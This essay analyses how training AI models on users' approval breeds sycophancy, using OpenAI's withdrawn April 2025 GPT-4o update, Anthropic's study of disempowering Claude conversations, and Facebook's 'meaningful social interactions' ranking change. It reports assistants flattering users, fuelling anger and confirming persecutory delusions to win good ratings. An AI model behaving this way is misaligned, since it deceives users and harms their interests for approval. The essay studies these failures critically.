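A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

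People cannot score every response, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict their judgements. Raters, who may be people or other language models, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and in the standard formula the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

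P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted chances fit the choices that raters made.

Suppose Ana has quarrelled with her sister and asks an assistant whether she was right and how to reply. In answer A, the assistant tells her she was right and drafts a cutting message. In answer B, it suggests that her sister may have a point and asks what Ana wants to happen next. If 60% of raters prefer A, its reward is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

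Reinforcement learning can turn this modest preference into a near-certainty. Developers commonly penalise the assistant for departing from its earlier behaviour, with a penalty of strength β. Under the behaviour with the best overall score, the odds of A over B are the original odds multiplied by e^(0.405/β). If β is 0.1 and the assistant used to give the two answers equally often, the odds become about 58 to 1. Ana and everyone else who asks, including the 40% who would have preferred B, then get the cutting message 98% of the time.

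Users rate an answer when they read it, before most of its consequences, so their approval is a proxy for their welfare. Ana can see whether the draft is clear and says what she wanted, but not yet whether her sister will forgive her. If she had asked for a spreadsheet formula, she could have tried it within a minute, and her rating would have reflected whether it worked. Ratings are therefore least informative about personal advice, where results come slowly. A paid rater who compares answers to someone else's question never experiences the results. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Who's in Charge?* that most preference data captures short-term preferences, so training on it may not serve people's long-term interests.

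The best-known result of this gap is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as seeking approval by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of improving the answers. A slight preference for agreement among raters when they cannot check who is right is enough to produce it, even if nobody wants a flattering assistant.

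### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The company said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Training already rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for its models. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

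Changes that look harmless one at a time can do this in combination. Suppose, using invented figures, that the primary signal scores the careful answer to Ana 0.20 higher than the cutting message. The new ratings signal shifts the scores by 0.15 in favour of the cutting message, and some other change shifts them by a further 0.10. The careful answer still scores higher if only one of these changes is made, but it scores 0.05 lower if both are.

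OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, on 2 May, listed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several possible contributors and added that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one by one. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that ratings were the main cause is OpenAI's own judgement.

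OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of test prompts | Generally good, including those on behaviour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
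| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

The A/B test could not have been an independent check on the new reward, because both relied partly on users' approval. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win approval through sycophancy would do well on them too.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec discouraged it. Researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, although a few testers felt uneasy about it. The company later called that the wrong decision.

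Users soon complained that the assistant had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news article. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

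OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said that behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, could now block a release on qualitative evidence alone, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, a trial phase for volunteers and announcements of even subtle updates. Testing for sycophancy fills a known gap in measurement. Letting testers' unease block a launch also gives the company a chance to catch faults it cannot measure. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training. This is a better proxy than a quick thumbs-up, but people can also be satisfied with a false belief for a long time.

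The company also learned that it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use for which quick ratings are least reliable.

### Highly rated conversations that may mislead

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for harm of this kind in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The researchers worked from automated summaries of the conversations. Anthropic gives the rates as follows:

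| What the conversation could distort | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes things up | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

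About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which was by far the more common subject. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

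When users' beliefs were at risk, it was most often because Claude agreed with them sycophantically, and rarely because it made things up. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that people were watching or persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In another, users repeatedly asked Claude to write romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged. Users mostly sought this kind of help themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back against the answers.

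Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when the text contained signs that the harm had already happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement, but stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. This is probably because ratings fall only when people notice the harm. Someone who writes back to say "it wasn't me" about a message they sent knows that something went wrong, while someone who has become convinced of a plot against them thinks the assistant helped them see the truth. Similarly, the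 developer would learn of Ana's regret if she came back to complain, but not if her sister stopped calling.

These results call for caution because people who rate conversations are not typical users. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues found the difference in every subject area, so subject alone does not explain it. Their claim that the automated ratings agree with human ones is weaker than it sounds. More than 95% were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a mild case rated as moderate counts as agreement.

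Signs of actual harm, as opposed to the potential for it, were rare. Only 0.048% of the December conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs of a distorted action. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

In the rated sample, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. This could have happened without Claude getting worse. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less to complain about, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

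Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to invite such answers, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the model to select the best response from increasingly large sets. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. If it had favoured disempowering ones, as users apparently do, it would have selected them more often from larger sets. The rate at which it selected them hardly rose or fell as the sets grew.

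Training on preferences therefore doesn't have to make an assistant more sycophantic. The effect depends largely on what the raters judge and how the developer combines their judgements with other signals. However, the test used unrealistic prompts, and the grading model was inconsistent. A preference model that fails to discourage harmful answers also offers little protection if another part of the reward favours them, as OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o.

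### Loneliness and dependence

Ratings and transcripts cannot show how people's lives go over weeks of use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, roughly eleven per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

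The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But Fang and colleagues did not assign how much people used it, so heavier use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show whether they would have been better off without it.

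The trial could have missed small effects. If each of the three modes had about 327 users, a simple comparison of two modes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would make somewhat smaller differences detectable, but the trial would probably still have missed an effect on well-being as small as changes to a feed usually have.

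Sharma and colleagues cite two later randomized trials of sustained use (Kirk and colleagues, 2025; Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) and report that neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed an assistant's personal advice but that doing so did not improve their well-being. If so, a user's decision to act on advice is weak evidence that the advice was good for them, even though acting on it takes more commitment than giving a thumbs-up. It is not evidence of harm either, since sensible advice can still change little.

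The evidence of harm from sycophancy in particular is more direct. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic assistant were less willing to repair the relationship afterward. In the same way, the answer Ana likes best could prolong her quarrel. The study measured people's willingness, which may differ from what they eventually do, so it doesn't show how many relationships suffer.

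### What developers say they aim for

In August 2025, three months after withdrawing the update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, which rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company said it cared more about whether people leave having done what they came to do, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful, and it said that satisfied users will want to subscribe.

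Return visits are ambiguous, like the length of Ana's evenings with the comedy clips. She might come back to the assistant every day because it keeps solving her problems, or because she no longer trusts herself to answer a text message without it. If daily visits were the measure of benefit, the most reliant users would be counted among the best served. Anthropic found signs of severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, including some with people who asked whether to shower or eat first.

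OpenAI announced some changes along with these aims:

- ChatGPT would remind people to take a break during long sessions.
- It would stop giving a direct answer to questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and would help people think them through instead.
- More than 90 doctors in over 30 countries had helped to write standards for evaluating complex conversations.
- A group of experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction would advise the company.

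The reminder is mild steering, since users can dismiss it and keep chatting. Withholding an opinion that a user has asked for is closer to paternalism, at least when the assistant has one and the user has not agreed to the rule.

Anthropic addresses this tension in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave. The constitution rules out flattery and discourages reliance that people would not endorse on reflection, but it also treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Both companies thus reject attention as a goal and appeal to something like a user's considered judgement. OpenAI names measurable quantities, which makes its aim easier to track but also easier to confuse with commercial success. A standard of reflective endorsement is closer to what many philosophers mean by a person's good, but a thumbs-up doesn't measure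 it, so a developer has to find another signal.

The companies have said less about results. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no figures. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. In a spring 2026 pilot, it ran analyses for Stanford and Oxford, each covering about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations. Arrangements like this could let outsiders check findings such as those of Sharma and colleagues, though Anthropic reviewed the set-ups and paid for the analyses.

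### The case for trusting users' ratings

Someone who distrusts developers could defend training on approval by arguing that a rating is the user's own verdict on something they asked for. Ana has known her sister all her life, while the assistant knows only what Ana has typed. If she wants the cutting message, a company that trains its assistant to withhold it replaces her judgement with a guess about strangers.

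The research on disempowerment gives this view some support. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't bad in itself, and that their results could reflect a robust human desire to defer. They also built a view of what is good for users into their measures. When they tested the preference model, they counted a direct answer to a question about values as disempowering, but not a refusal or a response that pointed users back to their own values. A person who wanted a frank opinion could reasonably prefer the direct answer. Some of the high ratings may therefore reflect a liking for straight answers rather than for being misled.

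The GPT-4o case also gives reason for caution about trusting developers instead. OpenAI's evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, and the company withdrew the update partly because of feedback from users. Users had given the new version good ratings, but they also complained about it. They give a thumbs-up to an answer or a conversation, but after using an assistant for several days they can notice that it praises every idea. The failure is therefore an argument against relying on such ratings more than against consulting users.

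This defence works better for advice and drafted messages than for beliefs. If Ana understands the likely consequences and sends the message anyway, overriding her choice requires a strong justification. But if an assistant falsely persuades a user that his neighbours are spying on him, his approval depends on that error. Even a desire theorist who counts only informed preferences would not treat his thumbs-up as evidence that the conversation was good for him.

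Letting people choose how their assistant behaves would avoid some of the conflict. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to let users choose among default personalities and steer a conversation with real-time feedback. If Ana chose a blunt assistant on a calm day, its disagreement during a quarrel would be no more paternalistic than a midnight lock she had requested. But she would need to know what she was choosing, since a personality described as "supportive" might also agree with her when she is wrong. OpenAI also limited its promise to safe and feasible adjustments, so the company decides which choices to offer.

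## What it means for a failure to go undetected

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o passed its tests, yet users were complaining about it within days, so whether that failure went undetected depends on whose detection counts. Someone who claims that well-meant steering fails without anyone noticing could mean any of four things:

- The number a company is trying to raise cannot show the failure, and may even rise because of it.
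- The company's experiments are too small or too short to pick up the effect.
- Users do not notice that they are worse off, or they notice but do not trace it to the system.
- Staff know, but the public or the people in charge do not, or those people know and do nothing.

Each of these needs a different remedy. A bigger experiment may reveal a small effect, but it does not help if executives ignore the result. If staff have written memos about a failure, it is undetected only by people outside the organization.

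Facebook's 2018 switch to meaningful social interactions (MSI) is a good test of all four because the company measured the change in several ways and many of the results later leaked.

### A target that quarrels could raise

A hostile comment earned as many MSI points as a kind one, so the score could not reveal that people were arguing. Facebook then used the same score to help decide which repairs to accept. Hagey and Horwitz describe an April 2020 briefing where Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive posts, proposed to Zuckerberg that the feed stop favouring posts likely to be reshared in long chains. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing the change, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

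This condition works against any repair that reduces quarrels. In the earlier example, showing the friend's photo (210 points) instead of the strangers' quarrel (336 points) would have lowered the score by 126 points, even though Facebook had said it wanted contact between friends. A company that judges repairs by the faulty measure will tend to reject the ones that work best.

Although the target could not show the failure, Facebook could still find it through other measures. Its staff surveyed users, examined the tone of comments and studied the false posts among reshares, and all of this work turned up problems.

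### What a survey of 100,000 people can detect

Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with MSI ranking and those in the holdout. The change may have had no effect, or an effect too small for the survey to detect.

Suppose each group has n people, and we measure well-being in SD. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2/n), which is the typical size of the error due to chance. By the usual 5% threshold, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of experiments to pass that threshold, the true difference d has to be larger still, by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

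n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

| True effect (SD) | People per group for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |

A test needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Ranking changes usually change broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so a routine test with a few thousand survey answers would probably miss their effects. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Facebook document from 2020 that called measures of users' sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

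The 2018 survey was much larger than that. Cunningham and colleagues do not give the split between the groups, but if it was even, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 SD. If only 10,000 of the 100,000 people had kept the old feed, it had the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.03 SD. Either way, it would almost certainly have detected an average harm of 0.05 SD.

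So would an average benefit of that size. Zuckerberg had justified the change by its effect on well-being, but within the year his company looked for that effect in a very large sample and did not find it. That result, which Facebook's researchers had in 2018, is a sign that the change was not achieving its stated purpose, though it is not evidence of harm.

An average can also hide a large effect on a minority. Cunningham and colleagues note that what looks like a 1% change for all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. If MSI lowered the well-being of one user in ten by 0.1 SD and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by only 0.01 SD, and a survey of 100,000 people, evenly split, would miss it about two times in three. On a site with two billion users, 200 million people would be worse off.

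If Facebook had known which tenth to examine, the survey would have been more than large enough, with about 5,000 of the affected people in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.057 SD. Without that knowledge, the company would have had to compare many subgroups, and some of the differences would have looked significant by chance. Several platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that people who differ in country, age and habits often respond very differently to a ranking change, while others thought that important differences were rare.

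Narrower questions are easier to answer. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it hard to improve general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, users reported 2% less negative comparison with others and no change in general well-being. Such a result doesn't show whether the narrower improvement did people any lasting good.

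### Three results from 2018

Two other results from that year seem to conflict with each other and with the survey of well-being. In one holdout test, 0.5% more people gave Facebook the highest satisfaction rating with MSI ranking than without it. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

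The rise in satisfaction was tiny. If 20% of users (an invented figure) had given the top rating before, a 0.5% rise would bring the share to 20.1%, or to 20.5% if Facebook meant percentage points. Even the larger rise is a net change of one user in 200. MSI was meant in large part to show users people who were important to them, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2019 document in which it had little or no significant effect on whether users thought the feed did this, or on their satisfaction with the feed.

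All three results can be true. Juan may think his feed has got worse but be just as happy with his life, because his feed is a small part of it. The share of users who give the top rating also doesn't measure how satisfied the other users are. If that share rose from 20% to 20.5% while the share who were dissatisfied rose from 20% to 25%, Facebook could truthfully report both more delighted users and many more unhappy ones.

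A holdout also compares two groups at the same moment, while users who say their feed has got worse are comparing it with what they remember. If everyone's feed got equally worse, including the feeds of people who kept the old ranking, users would report a decline but the holdout would show no difference. Hagey and Horwitz mention no comparison group for the summer surveys, so the decline could have had causes other than MSI, such as general disappointment with Facebook.

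### What a holdout leaves out

Everyone's feed might have deteriorated together, including the feeds of users whom Facebook had left on the old ranking. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted in response to MSI. Users on the old ranking still followed those publishers and parties, so they received posts written for the new ranking.

Suppose Juan gets the new ranking and Saanvi is in the holdout. The new ranking shows Juan more of his friends, which raises his well-being by 0.01 SD. Meanwhile parties and publishers become nastier, which lowers everyone's well-being by 0.03 SD.

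| | Juan (new ranking) | Saanvi (holdout) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the ranking itself | +0.01 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Effect of nastier posts | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Total | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.01 |

The company would record a small gain from a change that had made both of them worse off. In practice, the old ranking might show Saanvi fewer of the nasty posts, and then the experiment would measure only part of the harm. Recruiting more people or waiting longer would not help measure the rest, because the holdout group would keep receiving the same posts.

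Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading null results as proof that platforms have no effect on well-being or polarization. To measure the whole effect, Facebook would have had to change the ranking in some countries and not in others. The estimate would have been imprecise, because Facebook operates in a limited number of countries and they differ in many other ways.

### Experiments in which people leave Facebook

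Researchers can also study a much bigger change by paying people to leave a platform temporarily. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. This raised their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who stayed. In a later experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who left for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. Compared with the one-week group, the six-week group improved on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

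These results suggest roughly how large an effect of ranking could be. Detecting a gain of 0.09 SD takes about 2,000 people per group. If the switch to MSI had a tenth of the effect of leaving Facebook altogether, it would have changed well-being by 0.006 to 0.009 SD. To detect that, Facebook would have needed between 200,000 and 440,000 people per group, more than the 100,000 in its survey.

Deactivation has an effect large enough to measure, but participants know they have left Facebook and may say they feel better because they expected to. A holdout avoids this bias because participants do not know which ranking they have, but the change it studies is too small to measure easily.

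Facebook encountered this problem in its own experiment. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for American school districts suing Meta and other platforms, describes a study codenamed Project Mercury. In late 2019 the company and the survey firm Nielsen planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to combine surveys with records of their app and phone activity. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others.

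According to the brief, the company then halted the project and attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. Some staff disagreed. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, asked whether media coverage could explain the whole effect, and another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A third worried that if the company kept bad results to itself and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company.

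The allegations became public in November 2025. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told reporters that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). LegalReader also quotes him as saying that the pilot had tested ways to overcome expectation effects, and that the company did not continue because those methods had failed. He said the result made intuitive sense but showed nothing about the actual effect of using the platform.

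Stone's objection has some merit, but it applies equally to Allcott and colleagues' experiments, so it is hard to see why it justified not publishing this one. Meta could have published the pilot with the objection as a caveat. It could also have asked people beforehand whether they expected to feel better, then checked whether those who expected no benefit got one. A week-long pilot is weak evidence of harm however it is interpreted. It matters here because Meta had an unfavourable result in 2020 and outsiders learned of it five years later.

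The brief also accuses Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 the Senate asked the company whether it could determine if increased use among teenage girls correlated with increased signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered "No". The description of the pilot does not mention teenage girls, so it does not directly contradict that answer. But the senators had asked only about correlation, which is far easier to study than causation, and the company had been surveying teenagers about their moods since 2019.

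Most experiments of this kind have taken place in the United States and Western Europe. *Deactivation Experiment*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes plans for a global experiment after pilots with 894 people in three countries.

### Whether users noticed

If the surveys from the summer of 2018 are right, many users noticed that their feeds had got worse but were less able to say why. Facebook had announced the change, but users could not see the points, and someone who sees more quarrels in their feed may conclude that people have become angrier. One Facebook employee, commenting on the 2019 report about political parties, wrote of watching their mother become polarized (quoted in Metz). The mother might not have agreed, since people who come to dislike the other party more usually think it has given them good reason.

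People are more aware of compulsive use. According to the school districts' brief, the company defined "problematic use" as both lacking control or feeling guilty over Facebook and suffering harm to sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity, each at least very often. In 2018 it surveyed 20,000 American users and classed 3.1% as severe and 55% as mild. After it revised the questions in 2019, a survey of 42,000 people in several countries put problematic use at 12.5%. Because the questions and populations differed, the higher figure does not mean that the problem had grown.

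These people knew something was wrong, and in interviews some compared Facebook to an addiction. But the definition includes guilt, which suggests that some of them blamed themselves more than the app's design.

Users can also wrongly blame an app. In another of the company's surveys, one in five teenagers said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Their answers are good evidence of how they see Instagram's effect on them, but an unhappy teenager who spends hours on the app may have been unhappy already.

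### Who knew, and when

The leaked documents date most of what Facebook's staff learned about MSI.

| Date | Who learned of a problem | How |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | Data scientists | Users said in surveys that their feeds had got worse |
| Autumn 2018 | A senior official | BuzzFeed's chief executive complained by email |
| November 2018 | Research staff | An internal memo linked hostile comments to clicks |
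| April 2019 | More research staff | Two researchers reported the complaints of political parties |
| April 2020, at the latest | Zuckerberg | Stepanov briefed him on proposed repairs |
| September 2021 | The public | The Wall Street Journal published Hagey and Horwitz's article |

Staff had the first warning about six months after the launch. Zuckerberg was briefed after 27 months, though he may well have heard of the problems earlier, and the public learned of them after 44 months. The survey of the holdout may have stayed private for longer. Cameron and colleagues released the internal note "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout" in 2022.

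Ignorance is a plausible explanation at the time of the launch. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. Ignorance is no longer plausible by 2020, because Stepanov's team had a specific fix and early tests supported it.

Facebook did make the repair for civic and health posts that spring, but slowly and with some thought to appearances. Metz reports that when staff were choosing between 0 and 0.5 as the new weight for angry reactions in July 2020, they asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable". This suggests that outsiders might have got the problem repaired faster if they had known about it sooner.

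### What the courts have found

Lawsuits over young people's use of social media have tested some of the evidence about what Meta knew. The lawsuits mostly concern the design of Instagram and Facebook, and none of the findings below is about MSI.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who had used their apps compulsively as a child (KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). A majority of the jurors, but not all, found that the companies had known their platforms could harm minors and had failed to warn users adequately (CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*). Meta argued that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health. It has appealed (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

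In June a federal judge refused to rule for Meta without a trial in a case brought by 29 state attorneys general. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites 2019 emails that gave Zuckerberg research on problematic use, and quotes his sworn testimony agreeing that Meta knew such use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. The judge concluded that Zuckerberg and other executives "may have had individualized knowledge" of how addictive the platforms were. At this stage a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the states, so the order means that a jury could reasonably find against Meta, but does not establish that Meta deceived anyone.

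In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, ending a trial and settling the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Because a settlement does not establish what a company knew, the clearest court finding on that is the Los Angeles verdict, which concerns one woman and is under appeal. Zuckerberg's testimony is stronger evidence in one respect, because he himself admitted that Meta was aware of problematic use.

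### Which failures went undetected

The cases differ in who missed the failure.

| Failure | The measure the company relied on | Experiments | Users | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts under MSI | Rose with them | Revealed some of the effect on what people saw | Many said their feeds had got worse | Knew from 2018 |
| A small effect of MSI on well-being, if there was one | Could not show it | Could have missed it | Would probably not notice | Knew only that a survey had found no difference |
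| Compulsive use of Facebook | Can rise with it | Little evidence; surveys revealed it | Many reported it | Knew from 2018 |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Rose with it | Missed it | Complained within days | A few testers felt uneasy |
| False beliefs after conversations with Claude | Ratings stayed above average | None on this question | Seldom notice | Researchers, some of them at Anthropic, published the evidence |

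In every case, the company relied on a measure that could not show the failure or that made it look like a success. Failures are most often "undetected" in this sense, but it is also the weakest sense, because companies usually have other measures. The public took more than three years to learn about the hostile posts under MSI, but Facebook already knew about them. People who experienced compulsive use knew about it, but they did not know how common the company thought it was.

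Users who come to believe something false are a better example of people missing a failure that affects them, though others can still find it by reading the conversations. The best candidate for a failure that everyone missed is a harm from MSI, either a small one spread over many users or concentrated in a few, or one caused by changes in what everyone posted. But nobody has shown that such a harm occurred.

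A failure that nobody has detected cannot appear in any list of documented cases, so we cannot use such lists to estimate how common undetected failures are. The best-known examples of well-meant steering that went wrong are also poor evidence for undetected failure, because somebody noticed each of them early enough to write it down.

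## Changes made for users' good that held up

Several platforms have given up clicks or viewing time to make changes they thought would serve users better, and the benefit has lasted or grown. Most of these changes were less ambitious than MSI.

### Early losses that turned into gains

Facebook's formula includes quality rules, which lower the scores of items such as clickbait and links to "ad farms", sites crowded with advertisements. To test these rules, the company gave a random group of users a formula with fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than users with the full set of rules.

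A launch test of a week or two would have favoured dropping the rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that dropping them makes each remaining user 0.4% more active but drives away an extra 0.05% of users every month. After t months, the group's activity relative to everyone else's is

1.004 × 0.9995^t

The group is still 0.1% ahead after six months, but 0.2% behind after a year and 0.8% behind after two. The gain disappears at about eight months, so in this example even a six-month holdout would support the wrong decision.

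Facebook's two-year result may be flawed. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert group's report on recommender systems, warns that a holdout's feed becomes artificially poor if the company doesn't retrain the prediction models behind it. If Facebook didn't retrain them, some users may have drifted away because of stale predictions rather than clickbait. The result is probably also biased in the opposite direction, because publishers write for the majority, whose feeds penalised clickbait, so the holdout probably saw less of it than if Facebook had dropped the rules for everyone.

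YouTube had a similar result when it lowered the ranking of videos its software classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group, according to YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

Both companies had a commercial reason to wait. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for it. They would even accept a temporary drop in daily users if someone could confidently show that the number would later rise. These cases are good evidence that a change can benefit both users and the company. They don't show whether either company would have kept a rule that helped users but permanently reduced activity.

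### Fewer notifications

Instagram used to choose notifications by how likely people were to click on them. This method favoured notifications to people who would have opened the app anyway. If Juan looks at Instagram every evening at eight, he will probably tap a notification that arrives at five to eight, but it only brings his visit forward by five minutes.

Meta (2022) described a model that estimates how much more active someone is with a notification than without it. Instagram substantially reduced the number of notifications it sent by sending those with a large estimated effect, with no observed decline in engagement.

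Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports another significant cut in notifications, achieved by lowering the scores of repetitive ones. The share of notifications that people clicked on rose, but this is limited evidence of success because sending fewer notifications can raise the share even while people click less. If Juan used to tap two notifications out of ten and now taps one out of four, his rate has risen from 20% to 25% while his taps have halved. Fewer interruptions are probably good for most people, but neither clicks nor engagement can confirm it.

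### Counting what people dislike

Facebook's MSI metric gave a post credit for an angry comment. The company later tested counting signs of displeasure against a post, such as a user clicking the small "X" to dismiss it. People give negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions, but Facebook could train a model on that feedback to predict what other users would dislike.

Adding these predictions to the ranking raised several survey measures compared with a control group. "Worth your time" rose by 3.3%, "helps to understand political issues" by 3.9% and "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common. The survey answers are a fairly independent check because Facebook built the model from dismissals and similar feedback.

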